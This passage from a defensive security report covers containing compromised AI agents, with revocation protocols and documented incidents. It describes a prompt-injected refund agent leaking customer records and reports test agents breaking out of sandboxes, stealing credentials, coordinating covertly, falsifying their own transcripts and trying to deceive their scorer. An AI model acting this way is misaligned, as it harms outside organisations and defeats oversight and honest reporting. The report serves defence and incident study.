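The faster methods depend more heavily on other systems. Thirty copies of the refund agent need 720 tokens a day if each token lasts an hour, and 8,640 if each lasts five minutes. An identity provider can easily issue that many, but outages are a bigger concern. A ten-minute outage would leave about five of the copies without a valid token if tokens last an hour, and would stop all thirty if tokens last five minutes.

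Pushed events allow an organisation to use longer-lived tokens, which protect it from short outages but make a lost event far more damaging. According to CTHFM's online guide *Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE)*, tokens under Microsoft's feature can last up to 28 hours. An agent that kept such a token for the full 28 hours after a failed revocation could read another 33,600 records at the refund agent's pace.

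A receiver that gets no events also cannot distinguish a broken stream from a period in which nobody has revoked anything. The draft interoperability profile requires transmitters to send a test event whenever a receiver requests one. The customer database could request one every minute and switch to introspection if none arrived. This tests only the connection between transmitter and receiver, so it would not have exposed the fault in the Keycloak experiment.

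Quick revocation can also interrupt legitimate work. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* warns that when Microsoft's feature is on, a long-running operation fails if someone disables its account partway through.

When a service cannot reach the issuer to check a token, it must either accept the token anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Failing open lets work such as refunds continue, but it also admits revoked agents, and an attacker who can block the connection can keep their access. Failing closed stops an attacker with a stolen token, but it also stops every legitimate copy of the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang do not recommend one policy for every case, because the harm from an interruption depends on the application.

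One compromise is to fail open only briefly. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that soon expire unless they are renewed by a heartbeat, a repeated signal from the system in control. The retailer could let order look-ups continue for five minutes without a check, so that customers can still track their parcels, but fail closed at once for customer records, outside mail and refunds.

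## Work that continues after access is withdrawn

At 14:11:01, the retailer revokes the refund agent's access. Within seconds, the customer database rejects the agent's token, so the agent can't read any more records. But four tasks the agent started earlier no longer depend on that token.

| Residual work at 14:11 | Why it can continue |
|---|---|
| The mail sub-agent has 20 stolen records to send at 14:11:05 | It holds its own token |
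| 60 batch refunds are due to run at 18:00 | The queue runs them under its own account |
| A retry of a €45 refund is due at 14:20 | A scheduler stored the request after the first attempt timed out |
| The payment provider accepted a €30 refund at 14:10 | The provider already has everything it needs to pay |

After reading the poisoned ticket, the agent requested the €45 and €30 refunds and queued four of the 60 batch refunds. The retailer cannot assume that any of these six is genuine. The other 56 batch refunds are probably ordinary ones that customers are waiting for.

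### What each confirmation proves

An analyst could also stop the agent's process and cancel its tasks. Each measure returns a confirmation, but the confirmations together do not cover all four pieces of work.

| Confirmation | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer treats that token as valid | Other credentials work, and services finish requests they have accepted |
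| The process has stopped | One program on one machine has ended | Sub-agents, queues and timers elsewhere carry on |
| The service acknowledges the cancellation | The service received the request and may have tried to comply | Work already under way finishes |

Revoking an agent's token takes away its permissions, but a task it has already started may still be running on another company's server. Cancelling a task means requesting that the program running it stop. The agent may still hold a valid token afterwards, which it could use to start another task.

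Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancellation is only a request in both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. They think this is unavoidable because remote work may already have passed the point where anyone can stop it. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that cancellation and timeouts in widely used agent frameworks do not always stop an agent's effects.

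*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent that launched them, and recommends passing the interruption down to them. Heartbeat credentials can do this automatically if the heartbeat comes from the parent agent, as in a scheme described in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026). If the mail sub-agent needed a heartbeat from its parent every minute, it would lose access by about 14:12, but it might send the last 20 records first. The batch refunds would still run, because the queue has its own account.

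### The last chance to stop an effect

Whether the retailer can still stop a piece of work depends on how far it has got. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted. Only the service carrying out the request can cancel it, if it offers a way to do so. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the term "effect frontier" for the last point at which anyone can prevent an effect. The batch refunds reach that point at 18:00. The €30 refund may have passed it when the provider accepted the request.

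Santos-Grueiro tested this on Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs through servers called brokers. The test paused a write that Kafka had already authorised, deleted the writer's permission and waited until every broker had applied the deletion. When the write resumed, Kafka still stored it. Santos-Grueiro then added a fence, which refuses new requests under the deleted permission and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting the revocation complete. In a test installation, the fence prevented writes of the one kind studied from being stored after that report, and unrelated requests went through as usual.

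An empty queue can also mislead an analyst, because NATS, another messaging system, can report that no messages are stored or pending while a program is still acting on one it has already received. Santos-Grueiro chose the systems for their variety, so the results do not show how common such gaps are.

Some residual work can continue. Santos-Grueiro defines an authorisation as ended once nobody can use it again and no earlier use can still cause an effect the organisation would reject. The retailer could therefore let the 56 ordinary refunds run, as long as nobody can alter their amounts or recipients in the meantime. Some tools cannot guarantee that pending work stays unchanged. GitHub's own interface can block a merge if the code has changed since its review, but the MCP tool in the study had no such check. A controlled run confirmed that the tool could merge a different version from the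 one the reviewer had approved.

### Retiring the authority behind the work

Zhu and Wang start with a case in which all three confirmations arrive but the work continues. Two parties, A and B, each authorise the same remote worker. A's task puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. A controller then cancels A's task, receives an acknowledgement, revokes the token and sees the local process exit. But the message is already in the queue, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

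Leaving the worker running could let it finish A's task as if B had authorised it. Shutting it down would prevent this but also interrupt B's legitimate work.

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that retires authority at its root, the original grant from which all the work's permissions derive. For the refund agent, this is the retailer's decision to let it handle refunds. Versions of the grant are numbered, and the shutdown begins with a "cut", a single step that retires the current version, say 7, and moves the record to version 8. After that, nobody can issue, pass on or widen a permission under version 7. The same step freezes a list of every service and channel the agent's work can reach, and a list of the messages in transit between them.

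The cut alone does not stop work that services received earlier. Each service that can still act therefore sets up its own fence, which refuses anything that relies on version 7. If the mail service's fence is ready at 14:11:04, it refuses the sub-agent's email one second later, and the last 20 records stay inside the company. If the fence is ready only at 14:11:10, the email has already gone. The mail service must then produce a receipt that identifies the action and the authority behind it, and shows that the service accepted the email before the fence was ready. The order of entries in the service's own log shows which came first, so the retailer's clocks do not need to agree.

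Messages in transit are easy to miss. Suppose the order system passes a batch of refunds to the queue and then reports that it has nothing left to do. The queue, which the batch has not yet reached, reports that it is empty. Both reports are true, but the batch can still run. The protocol therefore gives every hand-over a unique ID and requires three lists to match:

IDs sent before the cut = IDs on the frozen list = IDs with a final outcome

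A message has a final outcome when a listed service accepts it, a fence refuses it, or it expires under an enforced deadline. The protocol compares IDs because totals can match even when one message goes missing and another arrives twice. If a service accepts a message, the protocol must also account for the resulting job.

Some jobs involve more than one grant, so the protocol records which grants would be enough to authorise each job and which it is using. A job that could run under either A or B can switch from A to B in a single step, provided B's grant is current and the job's remaining actions stay the same. A job that needs both A and B cannot continue without A. If a payments manager had separately approved the retailer's 56 ordinary refunds, the queue could switch them to that approval and pay them on time.

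### Three possible verdicts

The protocol collects signed reports from all the services, then returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" here means that the retired grant can have no further effects, even if some programs are still running under other authority.

| Verdict | Condition | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and all work under the old grant has ended, has a receipt or has moved to other valid authority | The retailer can account for all four pieces of work |
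| Not quiescent | Evidence shows that some work under the old grant is still live | The retry is still due at 14:20, and no fence blocks it |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and no live work is known | The payment provider has not confirmed what happened to the €45 refund |

If any work is known to be live, the verdict is always "not quiescent", even if other evidence is missing. Neither waiting nor the agent's own statement that it has stopped can change a verdict to "quiescent". The verdict can be "quiescent" even if harm occurred. If the mail fence is late, the 20 records have left the company, but the shutdown can still pass because the mail service has a receipt for them.

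If a service offers neither a complete list of its pending work nor a fence, a checker cannot confirm that it is quiescent, because an outsider cannot tell whether it is idle or has a delayed job waiting. Certifying such a service would sometimes be wrong, and refusing to certify it would sometimes hold up a shutdown that had already finished. Zhu and Wang choose to refuse, so a single provider that offers neither can leave the verdict indeterminate permanently.

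A payment company is unlikely to build a fence for a single retailer, but the retailer could send every refund through its own gateway and build the fence there. The only requests left to resolve would be those the payment company had already received, which it could resolve by reporting their status.

### What the tests can show

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and ran it through 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker scheduled an action before the shutdown began, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action. With cancellation alone, the system accepted the late action in both runs. With cancellation and a cut, it accepted the action in the only run. With a fence as well, it refused the action in both runs. It also refused late actions after a restart and those from a process that had started before the cut and still held outdated information.

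The remaining cases included a missing fence, a message in transit and a job that switched to another grant. All 17 ended as the researchers had specified in advance, and a separately written checker agreed with every result. The checker also rejected all 44 altered versions of the recorded traces, such as one with a message moved to after the cut, even though the researchers had recalculated the hashes so that they would not reveal the changes.

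The comparison is good evidence that the fence caused the difference, because the worker had scheduled the same action at the same stage each time. But 17 out of 17 should not be read as a success rate, because the researchers chose the cases and wrote both the program and the checker. They used no live providers, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a local file. The results show that a program can follow the protocol's rules, but not that real mail, queue or payment services can supply the evidence the protocol needs.

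Zhu and Wang also prove that the protocol never wrongly declares a shutdown complete, but the proof assumes that the list of services is complete and that every effect must pass a fence. The undeclared agents that Kale found would not be on such a list.

### Cutting one link to a shared agent

A SOC can also stop work that should continue. For example, the mail sub-agent might send delivery notices for the retailer's delivery agent as well as refund confirmations. If the SOC cuts off the refund agent and everything below it, customers stop getting delivery notices too.

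Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking single links instead. They draw delegations as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it authorises. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid chain of arrows connects it to a trusted starting point. Revoking a link therefore affects only the agents that have no other chain:

agents that lose authority = agents reachable with the link − agents reachable without it

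Removing the arrow from the refund agent to the mail sub-agent leaves the arrow from the delivery agent in place, so the sub-agent can still send delivery notices. Preventing it from using that authority to send the stolen records requires a check on each job, as in Zhu and Wang's protocol.

Simpler methods can also revoke too little. If the sub-agent had passed work to an agent at another company, a revocation that covered only the retailer's own systems would miss that agent. VERA signs every link and every revocation, so the other company can check for itself which of its agents have lost authority. The proof it checks must include a complete, signed list of the incoming links of each agent that loses authority. Otherwise, someone could hide a valid link and make a legitimate agent appear to have lost its authority.

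Liu, Yu and Jiang tested the method with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which produced 500 traces. They then simulated withdrawing 1,960 single links.

| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the link (VERA) | 100% | None |
| Cut off everything below the link | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid link |
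| Cut off only agents in the same organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that extended to another organisation |

VERA was bound to score perfectly because the researchers used its own rule to define the right result. The other methods' errors are more informative, but they depend on the workflows the researchers designed. Repeating each combination 20 times shows that the software is stable but adds no new workflows. The researchers also examined 28 applications by other developers and found components with more than one parent in 31 of 47 graphs. Those graphs show the order in which components run, so they only suggest that shared authority is common.

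The tests of forged evidence are less circular. The software rejected all 500 revocations with an unauthorised signature and all 260 proofs that left out a link. Speed is unlikely to be a problem. In a graph of 2,000 agents, working out which agents lose authority took about two milliseconds, and checking the signatures took just under half a second. Both steps run once per revocation, not on every tool call.

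When the SOC revokes several links at once, it should remove all of them from the graph before working out which agents are still reachable. If it revokes both links to the mail sub-agent but assesses them separately, it will find each time that the other link is still valid, and the sub-agent will keep its authority. Assessing links separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of two to four links from random graphs.

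VERA's rule requires only one valid authorisation, so it does not suit an agent that needs approval from two managers. It also relies on other systems to deliver revocations and does not cover work that services have already accepted.

### Restricting the agents around a suspect one

VERA decides which agents still have authority, but an agent can have valid authority and still be unsafe. The mail sub-agent may have the poisoned instructions in its own memory. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose restricting agents when another agent in the same chain becomes suspect, even if their credentials are still valid. At each request, the system works out what an agent may do:

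allowed now = permissions delegated to the agent ∩ permissions in the branch's current mode ∩ permissions the policy allows given the condition of the agents involved

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. A branch is the part of a workflow that belongs to one chain of delegation, and it can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. In jail mode, an agent might be able to read approved diagnostic material but not change or publish anything, or delegate work.

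If the refund agent came under suspicion at 14:05, the policy could stop the sub-agent from sending outside mail for that ticket without restricting its delivery notices. Restrictions can also pass from the sub-agent to the refund agent. If the sub-agent reads something malicious, the system reassesses the refund agent's work on the same branch but does not assume that the agent's other work is compromised. When information about a relevant agent is missing or too old, the system fails closed.

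Agent-ZTA could act sooner than VERA because it doesn't wait for someone to withdraw a delegation. But it relies on another system to detect the suspect agent, and it can only refuse later requests, so it would not stop the queued refunds unless they had to pass the same check when they ran. Jail mode only limits permissions, so isolating the program itself requires a separate sandbox. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples and logical arguments but report no measurements, so we don't know how well it contains an attack or how much legitimate work it blocks.

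### What the retailer can undo

Work that has had no effect yet is the easiest to deal with. The retailer can delete the four suspect refunds from the queue and cancel the 14:20 retry.

A completed payment needs compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one. If the €30 refund went to someone who was owed nothing, the retailer can ask for the money back or write it off. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as separate work that needs its own authorisation, so an employee or another system should handle it. The incident record should keep both transactions, because the unauthorised payment still occurred.

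The €45 refund is harder because the first attempt may have succeeded even though no answer came back. If an employee pays the customer again, the customer may receive €90. A provider can recognise a repeated request if every attempt has the same ID. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that an agent may change its plan after a timeout. The agent might split the €45 into two smaller refunds or use a different tool, and the provider would treat these as new requests.

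The retailer should therefore ask the provider about the original request before anyone pays again. If the thirty copies of the agent share a daily refund limit, the €45 should count as spent until the provider answers. Releasing that amount sooner could let the agents exceed the limit, but holding it indefinitely could block a legitimate refund.

The retailer cannot get back the 180 records that the sub-agent emailed before 14:11, but it can warn the customers, watch their accounts for fraud and ask the recipient's mail provider to act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the retailer generally has 72 hours after learning of such a breach to report it to the regulator.

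### Before the agent returns

The residual work adds several checks to the playbook's conditions for restoring the agent:

1. Each of the four pieces of work has a known outcome, with evidence from the service that carried it out.
2. The SIEM shows no successful action under version 7 of the grant since the fences went up. The search covers the sub-agent and the queue's account as well as the refund agent.
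3. The sub-agent's memory and unsent mail contain neither stolen records nor the poisoned instructions, and it has new credentials.
4. The refund agent has a new grant and new credentials. Zhu and Wang's protocol never reactivates a retired version, so if an old job reappears under version 7, the fences still refuse it.
5. The new grant is no wider than the old one, unless someone has approved the extra permissions separately.

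The retailer may want to restore its agent's access before the payment provider has answered. Zhu and Wang allow an organisation to isolate an unresolved part of a shutdown but not to declare it complete. The retailer could let the agent look up orders again and leave refunds to its staff until the provider confirms what happened to the €45.

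## How detection and containment went in documented incidents

Five incidents give an idea of how long detection and containment take in practice, although few dates are available for two of them. Outsiders caused one by stealing a chat agent's tokens. In three others, AI agents did the harm themselves while their operators were testing the agents' hacking skills.

### Stolen tokens from a chat agent

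Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift use those companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. According to Google's threat intelligence team, attackers used stolen tokens to export data from Salesforce from 8 August 2025 to at least 18 August.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token that connected Drift to Salesforce. This ended the attackers' access through Drift 12 days after the first known theft, but it also disconnected Drift for customers whose data the attackers had never touched. Revoking only the tokens with known misuse would have been worse, because a copied token looks the same as the original and any other stolen copies would have kept working.

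Even the mass revocation was too narrow, because it covered only the Salesforce tokens. Drift also held tokens for other services, and on 9 August the attackers had used some of them to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. With a list of all the services Drift could reach, responders would have known on the first day which other tokens were at risk.

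The attackers deleted the export jobs they had run in Salesforce, but the event logs survived, so customers could still work out what had been taken.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July, some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. Staff had seen signs of trouble since May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

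| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a search for open network services | Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic overloads the server that supplies their software packages, and monitoring raises an alert | Staff take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
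| 19 July | The monitoring tool reports unusual identity-related calls | Staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

Detection worked on 27 June, when responders traced the port sweep to the right test and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had had administrator control of the server since the previous evening, and they kept it for about nine days. Stopping the test would have meant little more than running it again, so under the cost rule described earlier, even a modest chance of real harm would have justified stopping it.

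The response on 5 July was more thorough. OpenAI preserved the server's storage for investigators, stopped giving new test runs a shared credential and blocked the flaw that the agents had used. But on 7 July OpenAI resumed the tests that had led agents to look for routes to the internet, and just after midnight UTC the agents were back online by another route.

Responders had found the message board a week earlier, but the managers in charge of incident response did not know about it or did not understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

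### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

The first confirmed disclosure of internal data from a Hugging Face production machine came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The agents were running their own commands there by that afternoon. About two-thirds of the intrusion's roughly 17,600 reconstructed actions happened that weekend, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

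Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, revealed the break-in through several signals taken together. According to the IT company noze, which drew on Hugging Face's later technical timeline, the SIEM and the runtime monitoring had both produced signals, but nothing raised their priority and nobody combined them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the signals were combined only late in the attack. Neither gives the time of the first alert.

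Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July. The last recovered action came after that, at 14:14 UTC, almost 58 hours after the first disclosure of internal data. The defenders' actions may not fully explain the attack's decline. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

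Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had obtained, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. The agents had encoded much of what they took, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Replacing only those would have left the rest usable.

The reconstruction also depended on some of the agents' logs, which Hugging Face happened to recover while fighting the intrusion. The logs were on a server outside both companies that the agents had used as their base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it matched those logs with records from its own platform. In the same passage, Hugging Face says the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI's list of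 the damage also includes four private code repositories that the agents downloaded and commands they ran on 41 production machines.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work usually takes. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A SOC that plans to use a language model in an investigation should check beforehand that the model will process logs containing real attack commands.

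### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used or who ran them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were also attacking, and some of the worst damage to those systems came after the alert.

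| Time (UTC) | Event on 19 July |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their container |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation. OpenAI described this exchange in a conference talk, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental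 attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies it as the moment when the company realised that its agents were responsible. The exchange came nine days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data.

Neither company could have connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents from its own records alone. Hugging Face saw the effects but had no access to OpenAI's test environment, and OpenAI had records of the agents' activity but had not tied that activity to the break-in. Matching credentials linked the two investigations, which is another reason to log token IDs.

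Cutting the agents off took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. Deleting accounts would not have been enough, because on 19 July one group of agents had regained administrator access with a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left behind, and they could use it to create new credentials at any time. OpenAI began a full rebuild of the affected systems. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but the inventory was incomplete, and on 29 July they found and shut down one more version of the model.

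OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI was testing against a known attack and gives no count of false alarms. Better detection would also not have fixed the decision on 27 June. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects the staff on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The rule would have stopped the agents at about 12:33 on 19 July, two hours before they read the 956 secrets.

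### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They did not examine how OpenAI detected the activity or responded to it, so OpenAI is the only source for the times of its alerts and decisions, except for its exchange with Hugging Face.

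Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Although a victim's logs show what an intruder took, they may be a poor guide to the intruder's motive.

In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators assessed, an agent had falsified part of the record, so that the command shown differed from the one that ran. The falsified parts they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed with records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators and OpenAI may be describing different copies of the record, but the investigators' finding supports the earlier advice to check an agent's log against logs that the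 agent cannot change. The investigators' data was also missing a small part of the agents' activity, and there was so much data that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, although they describe those agents as often unreliable.

### One hour at the AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident two weeks later, and its *Incident Report* describes a much faster response. AISI was comparing seven models on two cybersecurity challenges, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

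The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

The harmful activity had started on 25 July, however, so the exposure lasted about three days, and the response took up only the last hour. Responding faster would have gained AISI almost nothing. AISI blames its monitoring for the late detection, because it was a general check on network traffic and not built to watch the tests as they ran. In the refund agent's case, by contrast, the slow expiry of a token caused most of the loss.

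The alert also revealed only one of the affected runs. When staff reviewed all 122 runs, they found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outsiders had also noticed something wrong. The project's human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI doesn't give the times, so either of them may have spotted the agent before its operator did. But they probably couldn't have known whom to warn, because the agent was using invented identities.

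After the runs ended, AISI still had to deal with instructions that one agent had published on GitHub for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents had found and used these instructions. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material and notify the users involved before publishing its report, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August.

### Two cases with longer delays

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

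The other case concerns a portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's welfare and health benefits. The portal was accessed on 18 June 2026, and notification followed 84 days later, on 10 September. Until an affected organisation hears of an incident, it has no reason to replace credentials or save logs that it would normally delete. If it keeps logs for 60 days, it will have deleted the logs of the access before it learns of the incident.

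### The intervals compared

Each interval in the table starts at the first known harmful action. The OpenAI row covers the June takeover of OpenAI's package server, and the Hugging Face row starts with the disclosure of internal data on 11 July.

| Incident | First harmful action | First signal | Attribution to an agent | Containment | Notification or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | 8 August 2025 | Unknown | Does not apply, since people used the agent's tokens | 12 days for Salesforce, longer for other services | 18 days (Google's public report) |
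| OpenAI's package server | 26 June 2026 | Within 28 hours | Within 28 hours | 9 days, but agents were active again two days later | 10 days (server's developer) |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | Unknown | Within 5 days to an unknown agent, 9 days to OpenAI's | About 58 hours | 5 days (public disclosure) |
| AISI | 25 July 2026 | About 3 days | Minutes after the signal | Within an hour of the signal | Within 10 days (GitHub) |
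| Services Australia | 18 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 84 days |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least 3 months (public disclosure) |

How long the agents had depends heavily on when the count starts. If it starts at the takeover of OpenAI's package server, they had more than three weeks before staff began stopping the tests for good.

The signals at OpenAI and AISI were ones a SOC would also use against a human intruder: a port sweep, a failed server, unusual identity calls and traffic through Tor. None required a baseline of an agent's tool calls. Such fixed rules worked because the agents were attacking computer systems. The refund agent, which misuses approved tools, would not have set off these alerts.

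Hugging Face, the victim, contained the intrusion six days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents. OpenAI had the better opportunity to prevent the break-in because it had received its first automatic alert two weeks beforehand. At AISI, the response began with the operator's monitoring. In the Drift incident, it is unclear who noticed first.

OpenAI began with narrow measures and had to widen them repeatedly, from one server's credentials on 5 July to the shutdown of a whole family of models by the end of the month. AISI stopped everything at once, which it could do because no customer was waiting for the tests to finish. The mass revocation at Drift, by contrast, interrupted a service that companies were using. Revoking all access at the retailer would also interrupt a service in use, so its playbook starts with a partial suspension.

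The gaps in the logs also differed. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had focused on those agents rather than on research tests. The low alert counts quoted earlier for its coding agents are therefore little evidence about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many of OpenAI's research workloads also shared one credential for the package server by design, so OpenAI could not tell from the credential alone which agent had made a request. OpenAI is now introducing a minimum standard for identity and network monitoring across its research systems and adding more sensors to individual machines.

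### How far the cases can be generalised

Five incidents are too few to estimate an average detection time, and the sample is badly skewed. Organisations may have to disclose that their agent broke into another company, but they have little reason to publish a report about a misbehaving agent they stopped within minutes. Published cases therefore probably make detection look slower than it usually is. Undetected incidents are also missing, which makes detection look faster.

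Organisations' willingness to publish incidents also varies over time. CyberScoop reported AISI's case together with one from a private security tester, and both followed similar disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Several reports within a few weeks may mean that such incidents had become more common, or only that organisations had started looking for them and talking about them.

At least three of the five cases come from tests in which agents had orders to attack something and ran with weakened safeguards. OpenAI says its standard coding harness and instructions can reduce attacks on systems outside the task to less than 1% of the rate in its test set-up, though it calls these experiments preliminary. Business agents normally have no orders to attack anything, so these cases can't show how often such agents would cause similar harm.

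None of the reports counts false revocations, so they do not show whether an organisation that reacted as quickly as AISI would interrupt much legitimate work. The timelines may also change. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its description of the incident after publication to report limited use of four accounts on outside services.

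## Testing detection and revocation

In several of these incidents, one link in the chain worked and the next failed. For example, OpenAI's staff traced the port sweep to the right test but then let the test continue. An organisation can look for such weak points before an incident by testing each link separately and then the whole chain with a live agent.

### Do the records arrive?

The simplest test checks whether the SIEM receives a record of everything an agent does. The retailer could write a script that makes 1,000 numbered tool calls through the agent's normal harness and gateway, using invented customers, and keeps its own list of them. Two minutes later, the retailer compares that list with what each source has sent to the SIEM, matching individual calls rather than totals. If the SIEM has harness and gateway records for all 1,000 calls but database records for only 940, something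 is losing 6% of the database's records.

A record that lacks the agent's ID, or that ends up in an error table, should count as missing. The script should also make some calls that the gateway refuses, since records of refused calls are easy to lose.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests a broader test. A team picks a service account at random and times how long it takes to learn what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can access. The account that runs the retailer's queue would be a good choice because it carries out the refund agent's jobs under its own name.

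### Replaying recorded sessions

A replay test feeds stored records into a copy of the SIEM to see which rules fire. The retailer would replay the theft that began with ticket T-88213, along with a month of ordinary sessions. It has to shift all the timestamps forward by the same amount, or a rule that searches the last 15 minutes will find nothing. It should also keep the original delay between each event and its arrival. Otherwise, records that would have reached the rule too late during the real theft will arrive on time in the test.

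Small changes to the recording test the weaknesses of fixed rules. In one version, the agent reads nine customers' records per ticket instead of 20 a minute, and in another, the sub-agent starts a new trace.

A recorded run stays the same when a rule blocks one of its actions, so only a live run can show whether the agent would find another route. But live runs vary. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, recommends repeating each scenario, resetting the agent between runs, and counting an attack as successful if it works in any run. It also warns against letting the system under test grade itself, so the retailer should check the receiving mailbox and the database, whatever the agent reports.

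### A test agent that breaks a rule

Replays bypass the harness and the collector. To test those too, the retailer can run a test agent that does something forbidden but harmless. At a random time each day, it might read the records of ten invented customers and email them to an outside mailbox that the retailer owns. If the SOC gets no alert within ten minutes, someone investigates the monitoring.

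Tests should use a fixed script instead of a language model, because a model may not misbehave on request. In *AIR*, which presents a system that makes agents respond to their own incidents, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) gave a coding agent 30 tasks that involved deleting sensitive files. Only eight led to an incident. A detector would have had nothing to find in the other 22, so the lack of an alert would not have shown whether it could catch an incident.

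No detection rule should match the test agent's name, because the test would then pass even if the rules missed real thefts. Analysts should learn that an alert was a test only after they have dealt with it.

### Alert-only trials

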